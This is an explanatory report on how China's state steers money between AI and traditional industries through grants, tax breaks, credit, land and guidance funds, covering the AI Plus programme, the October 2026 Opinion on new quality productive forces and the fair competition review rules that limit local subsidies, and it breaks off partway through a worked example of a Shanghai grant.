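# China's industrial policy between AI and traditional industries: subsidies, monopoly limits and jobs

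## How the Chinese state steers money between industries

Industrial policy is government support for particular firms, industries or activities in pursuit of a national goal. China's leaders use it both to promote artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of productivity for every sector and to keep steel, textiles, machinery and other older industries in the country and modernise them. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls this approach an "industrial policy of everything".

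Nobody outside the government knows what China's industrial policy costs, because China publishes no budget breakdown that shows the total. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, compare two estimates. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that China spent at least 1.7 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2019, against 0.39 percent for the United States. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated about 4 percent for 2023. Much of the gap arises because the IMF team put a market value on cheap loans and land, and assumed that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones, which may overstate the total. Under either estimate, the state has limited room to spend, since government revenue has stagnated since 2020 and the overall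 budget deficit reached 9 percent of GDP in 2025.

### Who decides

The Communist Party's leadership sets the priorities. Under Xi Jinping, its general secretary, the Party has placed its own commissions, with permanent offices, above the ministries. In 2023 it added one for finance and one for science and technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the priorities into orders and plans. The most important of these is the five-year plan, and the fifteenth runs from 2026 to 2030.

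Several agencies under the State Council share this work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, coordinates plans across sectors. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes the roadmaps for manufacturing. The Ministry of Finance controls the budget and shares control of tax breaks with the tax administration. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), created in 2018, enforces competition law and oversees fair competition review, which officials must carry out before adopting a measure that could favour particular firms or places. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, can make some kinds of lending cheaper than others, and the securities regulator sets the conditions for companies to sell shares to the public.

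Provinces, cities and counties then carry out the policy. Their planning and industry offices answer mainly to the local government, not to the corresponding ministry in Beijing. DiPippo and colleagues find that the central government is strong at setting an agenda but weaker at controlling how local governments implement it.

### The instruments

A grant is cash from a public budget. The government can give it to a company directly or through the company's customers. Under the national trade-in programme, for example, a household that replaces an old car or refrigerator gets a discount, and the local government repays the dealer. The central government put about 300 billion yuan into trade-ins of consumer goods in 2025.

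The state also uses tax relief to favor technology and research. A firm with official status as a "high and new technology enterprise" pays 15 percent tax on its profits instead of the standard 25 percent. Since 2023, all qualifying companies may also deduct twice what they spend on research and development. At the 25 percent rate, this saves a firm 25 yuan more for every 100 yuan it spends on research than an ordinary deduction would.

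The state directs cheap credit through banks, and most of the large ones are state-owned. Under a facility that opened in 2021, a bank that lent 100 million yuan to a qualifying green project could borrow 60 million yuan from the central bank at a low rate. A 500-billion-yuan facility from 2024 similarly supports lending to technology firms and to factories that replace old equipment, so it serves both new and old industries. But banks tend to favour borrowers they already know, and many commercially minded manufacturers pay for new plant out of past profits. Directed lending therefore matters most to heavy industry and to companies with links to the state.

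Local governments can favour industries through land, since they sell the rights to use it. The IMF economists found that manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less for plots than other buyers paid within a kilometre and in the same period. The central government sets a minimum price for industrial land, but a province can start the auction at 70 percent of that minimum for projects on its priority list.

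Computing power is the scarce input for AI companies. Some cities issue computing vouchers, credits that cover part of a small firm's bill for renting processors in a data centre. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity costs for data centres that use Chinese AI chips, which use more electricity than foreign ones for the same work.

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that starts with public money, buys stakes in companies and looks for private co-investors. The best known, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund or "Big Fund", raised 139 billion yuan for the chip industry in its first round in 2014 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. By 2025 governments and their partners had committed more than 13 trillion yuan to guidance funds, but the funds had invested only about half of it. In research that DiPippo and colleagues cite, more than half of the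 local funds required a start-up to buy back its shares if it missed a revenue or stock-listing target, which makes the stake closer to a loan. The number of new funds fell by 32 percent in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *China's industrial policy confronts fiscal reality*.

Public procurement gives favoured firms a customer. In September 2025 the State Council granted goods made in China a 20 percent price advantage in government tenders, so officials treat a domestic bid of 100 yuan as 80 when comparing offers. The state can steer far more money through purchases by state-owned enterprises, which came to about 38 trillion yuan in 2022, against 3.5 trillion for government bodies.

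The mix of policy tools changes with the age of an industry. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to extract policy targets and tools from 3 million central, provincial and municipal documents issued between 2000 and 2022. According to Stanford FSI's summary, *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*, emerging industries tend to get subsidies and land, which help firms to enter, while mature ones more often get support for research, workers' skills, supply chains and consumer demand.

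Cash subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have all levelled off or fallen since their peaks, which came around 2022 for subsidies and tax breaks. The central government now relies more on funds, directed credit and mandates. When a state-owned power company must try out a new domestic machine, for example, the company bears much of the cost and risk. A smaller subsidy line in the budget is therefore weak evidence that an industry has lost support.

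### Why local governments copy one another

Local officials have good reason to chase whatever industry the national plan names. Their promotion still depends above all on economic growth, despite Xi's attempts to add other criteria. New factories also bring tax revenue, because localities keep part of the value-added tax and corporate income tax that companies pay.

Cities need new industries all the more because they have less money and the housing boom has ended. They could sell industrial plots cheaply because they earned so much from residential land, which brought in 75 percent of the value of all land sales between 2021 and 2025, although most of the area went to industry. This stopped working after 2020, when the central government limited borrowing by property developers and they stopped buying land. The property sector had once made up 20 to 30 percent of GDP, according to China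 Leadership Monitor. Local debt reached the equivalent of 18.9 trillion dollars by late 2025.

AI is one example of this copying. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies after the State Council published its first national AI plan in 2017. Each hoped to become a national hub. Guidance funds add to the duplication because their contracts commonly require them to invest in their home area, whether or not it has promising firms. Several cities have ended up financing the same kinds of chip plant or electric-car project. Xi complained about this at a conference on urban policy in July 2025. He named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

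Too many similar factories then compete for the same buyers, and prices and profits fall. In an ordinary market, some would close. One reason they often stay open, according to Trivium China's *Beijing takes aim at local government subsidy wars* (2026), is that the local governments propping them up are also competing, and none wants to lose its own plant. Chinese officials call the outcome "involution", destructive competition in which firms or localities copy one another and cut prices until few make a profit. Electric vehicles and solar panels are the usual examples. Zuo's *China's localities need 'profound reform' to draw investment, state newspaper says* reports that even the state-run Economic Daily, in a front-page commentary, blamed aggressive land deals, tax breaks and subsidies for uniform competition and local protectionism.

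SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford research centre's summary of work by Fang, Li and Lu, reports that firms have lower revenue, profits and productivity in "follower" cities, which copy industrial policies. Part of the gap may arise because cities with weaker administrations and fewer strong companies are less able to develop their own policies, and so copy more. Local rivalry has also had some benefits. DiPippo and colleagues credit local experimentation with much of China's earlier industrial success and warn that tighter central control could suppress it.

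### Traditional, emerging and future industries

Official documents sort industries into three groups. Traditional industries are the established sectors. In China Daily's *Manufacturing remains backbone of nation's economy* (2026), Wang Minghui, a research director at the State Council's Development Research Center, lists mining, metallurgy, chemicals, textiles, machinery, shipbuilding and construction, and argues against treating them as "low-end industries" to be phased out. Emerging industries, such as robots and new-energy vehicles, are newer but already have markets. Future industries mostly do not have markets yet. Yang and Qi (2024) report in *加强传统产业改造升级 培育壮大新兴产业和未来产业* that the industry ministry's plans for 2025 included new innovation policies for fields including quantum technology, biomanufacturing and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines.

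AI does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Wang lists it among the emerging and future industries, but its main use in policy is to upgrade the traditional ones. AI is still a modest industry in its own right. Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) puts the core AI sector at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies.

Traditional industries are much bigger. They generate about 80 percent of manufacturing output, according to Ma (2025), in *Tech innovation propels nation's industrial future*. Jin Zhuanglong, then minister of industry and information technology, gave a figure of over 80 percent in China Daily's *Traditional sectors bloom in new thrust*, but his list differs from Wang's. It includes food and traditional Chinese medicine and leaves out construction, which is not manufacturing. Jin also put strategic emerging industries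 at 13 percent of GDP, as the South China Morning Post reported, when all manufacturing made up 26.2 percent. Four-fifths of manufacturing would be about 21 percent of GDP, and adding the 13 percent for emerging industries gives about 34 percent, far more than manufacturing's total share. Some emerging industries must therefore lie outside manufacturing or inside the older sectors, such as a new alloy made by an old steelworks. The same overlap makes it hard to measure how much money goes to old industries and how much to new ones.

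The economic census counts workers by sector and has no category for traditional industry, so it gives only an upper limit on the number of jobs there. At the end of 2023, industry and construction together employed 164.3 million people, or 38 percent of the 429 million employees of companies and other organisations outside farming, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)*. That total includes workers in new factories as well as old ones. Industry without construction employed 114.3 million, slightly fewer than it had five years earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024). The core digital industries, a much wider group than AI, employed 36.2 million, according to the count that China's State Council published.

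Longport's *A Corner of Transformation*, a brokerage's digest of the census, shows that textiles, clothing and leather lost almost 2.9 million jobs between 2018 and 2023, while makers of metal products, machinery and electrical equipment added about 3.6 million.

### Three aims that can conflict

The government's first aim is technological self-reliance, the ability to make critical goods without foreign suppliers. This became urgent in 2018, when the United States barred its companies from selling components to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and again when it restricted exports of advanced chips. The government also wants employment and a broad manufacturing base. The current five-year plan calls for keeping manufacturing at an "appropriate share" of the economy, even as some textile and assembly work moves to Southeast Asia. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Xi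 "wants it all", meaning future industries, home-made chips and an upgraded industrial base.

China Telecom supplied a textile mill in Suzhou with an AI system that adjusts thread tension and spots flaws, and told Ma that productivity rose by 20 percent. That helps to keep textiles in China. But if productivity here means output per worker and the mill sells no more cloth than before, it needs about a sixth fewer workers. Self-reliance also costs money, because data centres with power-hungry domestic chips get cheap electricity, and the money spent on that is not available to the mill.

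The three have not received equal official attention. DiPippo and colleagues searched Chinese academic journals for phrases linked to 13 policy goals and ranked the goals by how much more often their phrases appeared in 2025 than in 2015. Self-reliance came first, and employment and wages came last. Because Chinese scholars take cues from the Party, the ranking is a guide to official emphasis, but it does not measure spending. In a sign of a correction, the State Council told local governments on 23 October 2026 to "exercise prudence" over AI in labour-intensive industries. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) considers the bluntness of this instruction new.

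### Timeline, 2015 to November 2026

- 2015: The government launches Made in China 2025, a plan to build up a defined set of advanced industries.
- June 2016: The State Council introduces fair competition review.
- 2017: The State Council publishes its plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030.
- 2020: The central government curbs borrowing by property developers, and a two-year crackdown on large technology platforms begins.
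- 2023: Xi introduces the term "new quality productive forces" for growth driven by technology; in December eight agencies set targets for upgrading traditional manufacturing by 2027, as China's State Council announced.
- January 2025: The State Council orders guidance funds to reduce duplication.
- August 2025: The government releases AI Plus, the programme to put AI to use across the economy.
- March 2026: The fifteenth five-year plan appears, and the State Council announces a list of subsidies that local governments may not offer.
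- October 2026: The Party and the State Council publish guidelines that pair old industries with new ones, as Tao and Ma (2026), in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*, report; China Daily's *Top-level policies to boost new quality productive forces* (2026) describes them as the first systematic policy document on the subject.
- November 2026: A Party publication warns against building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026).

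## What national plans ask of AI and of traditional industries

China's central authorities set out industrial policy in several kinds of document. A five-year plan covers the whole economy, and the national legislature adopts it. An "opinion" is an instruction from the Party's Central Committee, the State Council or a group of ministries that tells lower levels of government what to work towards. These documents are good evidence of what the leadership intends but weak evidence of spending, since few contain a budget. They cannot show results, because officials write them before the work begins.

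The texts also treat industries as connected. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026), a review of Chinese-language sources, found that policy concentrates on technological links between the government's categories of industry. For example, a future industry becomes an emerging one when scientific advances lead to products that sell. A plan for AI can therefore also cover steel if steelworks are among the customers.

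### Two earlier plans

Naughton (2021), in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy*, dates the revival of Chinese industrial policy to 2006 and the start of a new phase to 2015, when the government began to aim at a technological revolution. That year's Made in China 2025 plan picked ten sectors that were to reach world-class standard within a decade. AI was then a minor part of policy. It was the eleventh sub-item in the State Council's 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, according to *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

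Two years later the State Council issued a separate plan for AI, the New Generation AI Development Plan. It set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. Xinhua's figure for 2025, over 1.2 trillion yuan, exceeds that, although the two numbers may not cover the same companies.

### AI Plus, August 2025

The State Council's opinions on AI Plus cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, social well-being, governance and international cooperation. The target adoption rate for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" is above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, cars and household robots. Agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

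The goal does not specify what the 70 percent is a percentage of. Geopolitechs takes it to mean people, and compares the pace with the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. Officials could equally count companies or devices, and the choice matters a great deal for traditional industries. The country may reach 70 percent quickly if a steelworks counts as an adopter once its sales office uses a chatbot, but it will take much longer if AI has to run the rolling mill.

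Traditional industries take up little of the text. The State Council encourages companies to build AI into their strategy, organisation and processes, and expects this to modernise traditional industries and open up new ones. It wants AI used at every stage from design and testing to production and services, along with better industrial software and more skilled workers. A separate passage on farming covers plant breeding, drones and farm robots.

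Under the opinions, officials should also promote AI in dangerous jobs and in those that are short of workers, assess the risks to employment, and steer innovation towards fields that can create many jobs. The State Council asks for more fiscal and financial support and a role for state capital, but it names no sum.

### AI in the factory, January 2026

The industry ministry and seven other bodies turned the industrial part of AI Plus into a programme with numbers. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) set these goals for 2027:

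- three to five general-purpose AI models in deep use in manufacturing, and specialised models for every sector
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses, widely adopted
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to learn from
- two or three companies with global influence that dominate their "ecosystem" of suppliers and users

All of these are easier to check than the 70 percent goal because officials can count what has been built or selected. But a province could supply its share of agents and datasets without any factory producing more cloth or steel from the same labour and capital.

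An appendix covers manufacturing sector by sector, giving old industries as much attention as new ones. The translator notes that its first two sentences, on manufacturing as the mainstay of the economy, come from the first line of Made in China 2025. For steel, the ministries want models of the whole production process. A steelworks makes iron, refines it into steel, then casts and rolls it, so a fault from an early stage may show up only at the end. The models should monitor critical equipment in real time, adjust settings as conditions change, predict the properties of the finished product and trace defects to their cause.

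In textiles and clothing, the ministries want AI to find fashion trends in consumer data and let shoppers try on clothes virtually. In mills, they want it to monitor yarn tension to the micron and repair blemishes automatically. The Suzhou mill that uses China Telecom's system already does something close to this. The ministries also want machines that sort waste textiles by the light they reflect, so that more can be recycled.

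Neither of those entries mentions workers, but the shipbuilding entry does, presenting "manpower-saving" production as a demand to be met by automating cutting, welding, spraying and logistics. That may suit shipyards that cannot find welders. It also shows how AI Plus's general instruction to protect jobs can be weakened by the time ministries write guidance for one industry.

A second appendix advises companies to assess how digital they already are, then start with management and design and bring AI into testing and production in stages. It recommends that they rent computing power from a cloud provider first, and that they improve their instructions to an existing model and connect it to their own documents before trying to retrain it. In production, it advises them to track the share of goods that pass inspection, along with missed faults and false alarms. This cautious order should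 help older manufacturers with thin profits, since the cheap steps come first.

The programme has no new budget. The ministries are to plan how to use "existing funding channels" and draw on the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, while local governments may issue vouchers for computing power and models. A mill that needs new sensors before it can use any of this support must therefore pay for them from its own profits, a bank loan or one of the equipment-renewal schemes.

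### The five-year plan and the "real economy"

Xi told senior officials in January 2026 that China had drawn up and carried out 14 five-year plans and that the practice was one of its political advantages. The fifteenth plan appeared in March. Party members then study the text. *2026 年 4 月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), a reader for Party branches in one of Beijing Institute of Technology's schools, devotes about a hundred pages to the plan's outline.

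The Party's recommendations for the plan, from October 2025, put the real economy first among twelve strategic tasks, according to China Policy's *Beijing is talking about the real economy again*. The "real economy" is the production of goods and services, which officials contrast with a "virtual economy" of finance, property and speculation. When Xi presented the recommendations, he listed improving traditional industries first, then fostering emerging and future ones, and then consolidating the base of the real economy. Before the legislature adopted the plan, Arcesati expected AI to link the plan's policies on industry, science, energy, data and education, and expected a push for "deep integration" of AI into manufacturing, mining and chemicals.

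The plan promises to keep manufacturing at an "appropriate share" of the economy but sets no percentage, so officials could let the share fall further without clearly breaking the promise. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, put the share at 24.7 percent of GDP in 2025, down from a peak of about 32 percent in 2006, and described it as stabilising within a reasonable range.

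Xi began defending older industries before the AI programmes started. In December 2016 he told the annual economic work conference that China must never let the real economy shrink or become hollow, and that it could not copy countries that had turned to the virtual economy. In May 2023 the Party's financial and economic commission, which he chairs, warned against simply phasing out traditional industries as "low-end". In March 2024 he told legislators from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province, that developing new quality productive forces did not mean neglecting or abandoning traditional industries. In an April 2025 speech, later reprinted as Xi (2026), he called for work on traditional, emerging and future industries at the same time.

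The reprint was part of a wider campaign. On 16 May 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, devoted much of an issue to the real economy. It printed 15 extracts from Xi's remarks, an article on manufacturing by Li, and one on how finance fails industry by Mo Wangui of the central bank's research institute. Xinhua's *Xi's article on boosting real economy to be published* (2026) reports that Xi asks for the real economy to get priority in resources, "production factors" and policy.

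China Policy interprets the issue as a reaction to the mood of 2024 and 2025, when share prices rose, AI construction boomed and some officials praised digital assets. Borrowing to buy shares passed its 2015 peak in September 2025. The extracts from Xi date from December 2016 to December 2025, so the issue marks a change in emphasis rather than doctrine.

The campaign did not oppose AI. In the official view that China Policy describes, AI is productive when it helps with inspection, scheduling, energy use or maintenance, and suspect when it mainly raises share prices. Mei Hong, president of the China Computer Federation, similarly counts software, telecommunications and electronics as part of the real economy. Two weeks later, *Qiushi* carried another article by Xi, on future industries. According to China Information News (2026), he wrote that these should develop together with emerging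 and traditional industries, at a pace that depends on strategic need and how mature the technology is.

### The Opinion of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council issued their *Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). Four of its 19 numbered items cover traditional industries, emerging industries, future industries and AI.

| Item | What it names | What it asks for | Money it mentions |
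|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Traditional industries | Mining, metallurgy, chemicals, light industry, textiles, machinery, shipbuilding, construction | Upgrade with digital and green technology; renew equipment; strengthen China's position in global production | More funding for technical upgrades; tax relief on that investment |
| 7. Emerging industries | Information technology, new energy, new materials, smart electric cars, robots, biomedicine, high-end equipment, aerospace | Build regional clusters that complement one another; avoid involution | None |
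| 8. Future industries | Quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence, 6G | Explore several technical routes, uses, business models and rules | A mechanism for rising investment and shared risk; existing fiscal policies; outside capital |
| 10. AI Plus | Smart cars, AI phones and computers, humanoid robots | Transform traditional industries; spread AI to all sectors; supply computing power, algorithms and data | None |

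The leadership wants to defend and improve the older industries, and nothing in item 6 calls for shrinking them. Item 6 is also the only one of the four items that promises manufacturers both funding and tax relief. Item 7 is mostly about coordination, because the risk in emerging industries is that too many places choose the same one. Future industries are less certain, so item 8 leaves the choice of technology open and calls for the state to share the risk.

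The table understates support for new industries because the Opinion covers finance separately. Under Item 16, long-term capital should go to companies that are young, small and working on "hard" technology. Old textile firms rarely fit that description. Together, the two items suggest that established manufacturers will get help with new equipment, while young technology companies will get investors. Neither item gives an amount, so the Opinion doesn't show which group will receive more.

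Item 10 of the Opinion covers both traditional industries and new devices, and its first task is the transformation of traditional industries. The Opinion also calls for national pilot bases, where companies can test AI in industrial conditions before they install it. Liu Zhenzhong, who heads a research office on new quality productive forces under the NDRC, says in Wallstreetcn's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动* that AI is hard and expensive to bring into a factory. He says the bases should greatly reduce the cost of trial and error, and adds that the policy does not mean simply giving up traditional industries.

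One of the Opinion's four guiding principles is to "establish the new before breaking the old" (先立后破). Lin Xiaofeng, deputy director of an NDRC innovation centre, says this principle sets the pace of change. A steel town that hopes to rebuild its economy around robots, for instance, should have robot factories with workers and orders before it closes the steelworks. Otherwise it could lose wages, tax revenue and the suppliers that robot makers need. The Opinion's closing section tells officials to prevent the hollowing out of industry and gaps between old and new industries, and warns against bubbles and blind investment.

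A weakness of the principle is that the Opinion gives no test for when a new industry is established. A mayor could cite the principle for years to keep a loss-making mill open, which would prolong the involution that item 7 tells officials to avoid. The outcome will depend largely on how Beijing judges local leaders, whom the Opinion tells to adapt to local conditions while coordinating with the rest of the country.

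### What three million documents show

National plans are a small part of China's industrial policy. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, by Fang, Li and Lu, is the most detailed study so far of the rest. It draws on 3 million documents (3.3 million according to the current abstract) from a legal database at Peking University and from government websites.

They counted a text as industrial policy only if a government issued it and it contained specific measures, favoured a particular industry or activity, and aimed to change the long-term structure of the economy. A pandemic relief scheme, for example, would fail the last test.

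The language models that read the texts can produce plausible but made-up answers, especially for long documents. The economists therefore split difficult questions into smaller ones, had the models quote the relevant passage, and checked that the quotation appeared in the document. For the most important tasks they combined the answers of several models, and they checked a random sample by hand.

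The models classified 768,387 texts, about a quarter of the total, as industrial policies. A keyword search of titles found at most 328,495, even with a fairly generous word list. Provinces issued 45 percent of the policies, cities 39 percent and the central government 13 percent. About 70 percent supported an industry, 29 percent regulated one and 1.5 percent were meant to restrain one.

Cities aim to upgrade traditional industries about as often as they aim to promote emerging ones, in 14 percent of their policies compared with 13 percent. Within manufacturing, though, the share of policies for emerging and high-skill industries rose steadily even before AI Plus. In that period, governments also gave subsidies and financial help to skill-intensive manufacturers more often than to other manufacturers, and relied less on market protection for them.

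The study is less informative about AI. Its closest category is technology-related services, such as software and the internet, which 20 percent of policies target. The data also end in 2022, before Xi introduced the term "new quality productive forces."

Fang, Li and Lu measured copying by comparing the industries that cities in the same province targeted each year. Their index is the number of industries that two cities share, divided by the square root of the product of the two cities' totals. Two cities that each target 30 industries and share 15 score 0.5, and identical lists score 1. The average score rose markedly over the period. In an average year a city's policies covered only 7 percent of industries, so the rise was not due to cities targeting everything. Yet 51 percent of city policies claimed to adapt to local conditions, and the growing overlap is a good reason not to take those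 claims at face value.

Some of the similarity between cities' choices of industries comes from the central government. Before 2013, a city's choices had little connection with the central government's, apart from what came through the province. The connection became clear afterwards, as Xi centralised power. Some of the similarity also comes from transfers of officials. When a mayor or Party secretary moved to another city, that city became more likely to target industries that the previous one had favoured.

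Cities that joined late were less likely to pick industries in which they already had an advantage over other places, and they relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land. Their policies also attracted less new capital per company than those of the cities that joined first.

Stronger control from Beijing would not necessarily solve this. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) find that top-down industrial policies tend to suit local conditions poorly and do less for industrial growth. They also find that when localities have more freedom, rivalry between local officials distorts policy. Overall, they estimate that centralisation has clearly done more harm than good. These findings matter for the Opinion because it asks for both central coordination and local adaptation.

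Fang, Li and Lu also matched the documents with company tax records to see whether supported industries received more money. Companies in industries that a city's policies supported received about 6 percent more in subsidies. When the economists followed the same companies over time, the difference fell to 1.8 percent. Supported companies were also slightly more likely to have long-term loans, but any gain in productivity was short-lived. The economists call these findings descriptive, because governments may choose industries that are already changing for other reasons. Still, the gains were small, so a mention in a plan does not necessarily mean a large transfer of money.

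### Whether the goals are achievable

Arcesati, who writes for the Berlin research institute MERICS, regards the 70 and 90 percent goals as aspirations. She argues that they are meant to signal to officials and companies where to direct their effort, and that the details of how to carry them out are in the sector and provincial plans. She doubts that success is assured, because local governments are short of cash, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and state-owned enterprises can be slow to change. Very fast automation could also disrupt the labour market.

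Chinese officials are more confident, at least about factories. Li Lecheng wrote in *Qiushi* that AI had reached over 30 percent of large industrial companies by the end of 2025. This figure does not measure progress toward the AI Plus goal of 70 percent, which refers to devices and agents across society. Mo Wangui was more critical in the same issue, conceding that capital crowds into late-stage projects and pushes up their valuations, while young companies go short. If so, the capital is not reaching the companies that item 16 of the Opinion is meant to help.

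Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe a rush by local governments after the 2017 plan that supports parts of both views. A national goal can evidently get local governments to act even when its wording is vague. But the rush also shows how easily they all do the same thing, and a city that wants to report a high adoption rate has a strong incentive to count doubtful cases.

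Arcesati suggests a better measure, the rise in output per worker in each industry. The October Opinion uses a similar one, naming a large increase in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) as the core sign of new quality productive forces. Unlike the adoption rate, that increase has no target figure or date.

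## Rules that limit subsidies and local investment in AI

China has no national ceiling on subsidies for AI projects. National rules instead restrict how officials choose the companies they help, which governments may start an investment fund and which industries a fund may invest in. The State Council's *Fair Competition Review Regulations* (2024) do not mention AI, and the October 2026 Opinion mentions it but sets no limit on public support for it.

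A list of banned subsidies could still limit AI subsidies. Huanqiu's *国务院常务会议提出对地方财政补贴实施负面清单管理* (2026) reports that a State Council meeting in March 2026 called for a single national "negative list" of subsidies that local governments may not pay. The article does not mention any specific industry or amount.

### What officials may not give

China has had fair competition review since 2016, but it had a weaker legal basis until the Regulations on Fair Competition Review took effect on 1 August 2024. They are the first administrative regulation to explicitly require the review, according to the law firm Fangda's *New Regulations on Fair Competition Review effective since 1 August* (2024). Officials must carry out the review while drafting a measure.

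Fair competition review covers almost any government document that affects business, from national laws to a deal with one company. SAMR's *Implementing Measures for the Fair Competition Review Regulations* (2025), in force since 20 April 2025, expressly include agreements and memoranda that officials sign with businesses. A city therefore cannot avoid review by promising money to an AI developer in a contract instead of a public scheme.

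SAMR officials told Xinhua's Zhao that the Regulations contain 19 prohibitions in four areas: market entry and exit, the movement of goods and resources, production costs, and business conduct (*《公平竞争审查条例》将于8月施行 为保障公平竞争作出制度安排*). Subsidies fall mainly under production costs, in Article 10, and the implementing measures give examples of what that article prohibits.

| Form of help | What officials may not do for "specific" companies |
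|---|---|
| Tax | Reduce or cancel a company's tax; help it pay less by improperly changing its legal form; offer companies in a chosen industrial park an estimated tax bill as a hidden discount |
| Grants and rewards | Name the recipients directly; pick them from a list with unclear or unreasonable entry conditions; favour one type of ownership; pay outside companies on condition that they move their registration, pay tax or report their output locally; unlawfully refund tax after collecting it |
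| Land, fees and insurance | Offer cheaper resources to named companies or without clear, objective conditions; waive or postpone administrative fees; reduce or postpone social insurance contributions |

These bans target local governments that create their own tax breaks. They do not apply where a law, an administrative regulation or the State Council has authorised the benefit, so national tax breaks, such as the 15 percent rate for high-technology firms, are still allowed.

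The word "specific" matters most in practice. Article 46 of the implementing measures defines specific companies as those that a policy singles out, openly or in disguise, and excludes companies that qualify under fair, objective, clear and non-exclusive conditions. A city may therefore offer 50 million yuan to every AI developer that passes a published test, but not to a single developer because officials favor it. Article 10 does not cap the amount.

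Other articles limit how officials compete for investors. Officials may not obstruct a company that wants to leave, for instance by requiring it to operate locally for a certain number of years. They also may not force an outside company to open a branch, make a local branch a condition of bidding for public contracts, or set unreasonable demands for how much it must invest, produce or pay in tax. Such terms have helped cities turn subsidies into lasting revenue. Without them, a city that pays an AI start-up to move in has less protection if the start-up takes a better offer elsewhere two years later.

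### The exceptions

A measure that harms competition can still go ahead under Article 12 if it serves one of these purposes:

- national security and development interests
- scientific and technological progress, and the country's capacity for independent innovation
- energy saving, environmental protection, disaster relief or another public interest
- another purpose set out in law

Besides meeting the purpose requirement, the drafters must show that no alternative would harm competition less, and must set a reasonable time limit or a condition for ending the measure. Under the implementing measures, the time limit must be the shortest that will achieve the aim. They must explain all of this in a written conclusion.

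Support for AI could plausibly qualify under either of the first two purposes. A city that supports a new model designed for Chinese chips can cite both self-reliance and innovation. A city that pays a clothing factory to install inspection software already on the market has a weaker case, because the factory isn't developing new technology. The exceptions therefore give officials more room to favour particular AI developers than particular AI users.

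### Who reviews, and what follows a breach

Who reviews a measure depends on who will issue it. A department reviews any measure it issues in its own name, and the lead drafter reviews a measure that several departments issue together. Since 2024, measures issued by a county, city or provincial government have needed a review by the market regulator at the same level, working with the drafters. The drafters do a preliminary review and send it to the regulator with the text. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has the same role for measures that the State Council will issue.

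Both arrangements have a weakness. An industry bureau that wants to attract robot makers has little reason to find fault with its own subsidy. The city's market regulator is more detached, but it is part of the same city government and would have to object to a plan the mayor may already have announced.

Reviewers must consult interested parties, including competitors, suppliers, customers and trade associations, though the implementing measures let them restrict consultation when a policy needs to stay confidential. Reviewers may not approve a policy that breaches the prohibitions and fits no exception, and a government may not issue a policy that has not been reviewed.

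Anyone can report a suspected breach to a market regulator. The regulator has 60 days from receiving a complete complaint to investigate, or longer in complicated cases. It also makes spot checks, and can focus on industries or regions that attract many complaints. If it finds a breach, it presses the drafters to correct the measure. If they miss the deadline, the regulator one level up can summon the head of the department, point out the problem and demand a plan to fix it.

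The strongest sanction is disciplinary action against the officials directly responsible, which the regulator can recommend where a breach has had serious harmful effects. The regulator can also refer a case to the antimonopoly authorities if officials appear to have abused their administrative power to restrict competition. SAMR has revised the rules for those cases, with clearer procedures and formal disciplinary mechanisms from 1 February 2026, according to MLex's *China antitrust regulator releases revised rules prohibiting abuse of administrative power* (2025).

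Neither the Regulations nor the implementing measures provide for fines on local governments or require companies to repay improper subsidies. A company that has already received the money therefore risks little from the review beyond losing later payments if the city withdraws the scheme, while the officials face personal risk.

### A 20 million yuan grant in Shanghai

If Shanghai wanted to give a machinery maker 20 million yuan to put AI into its production line, the way the city arranged the grant would determine whether it passed the review.

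The review clearly covers the grant, whether the city announces a scheme or signs an agreement with the manufacturer. If the municipal industry commission issues the scheme in its own name, the commission reviews it itself. If the municipal government issues the scheme, or its general office forwards it, Shanghai's market regulator must also review it.

The reviewers would next look for legal authority. The drafters could cite the October 2026 Opinion, which calls for more funding to help manufacturers upgrade their technology. But a careful reviewer would not want to rely on it alone, because a general instruction to support upgrading is weak authority for paying a particular company.

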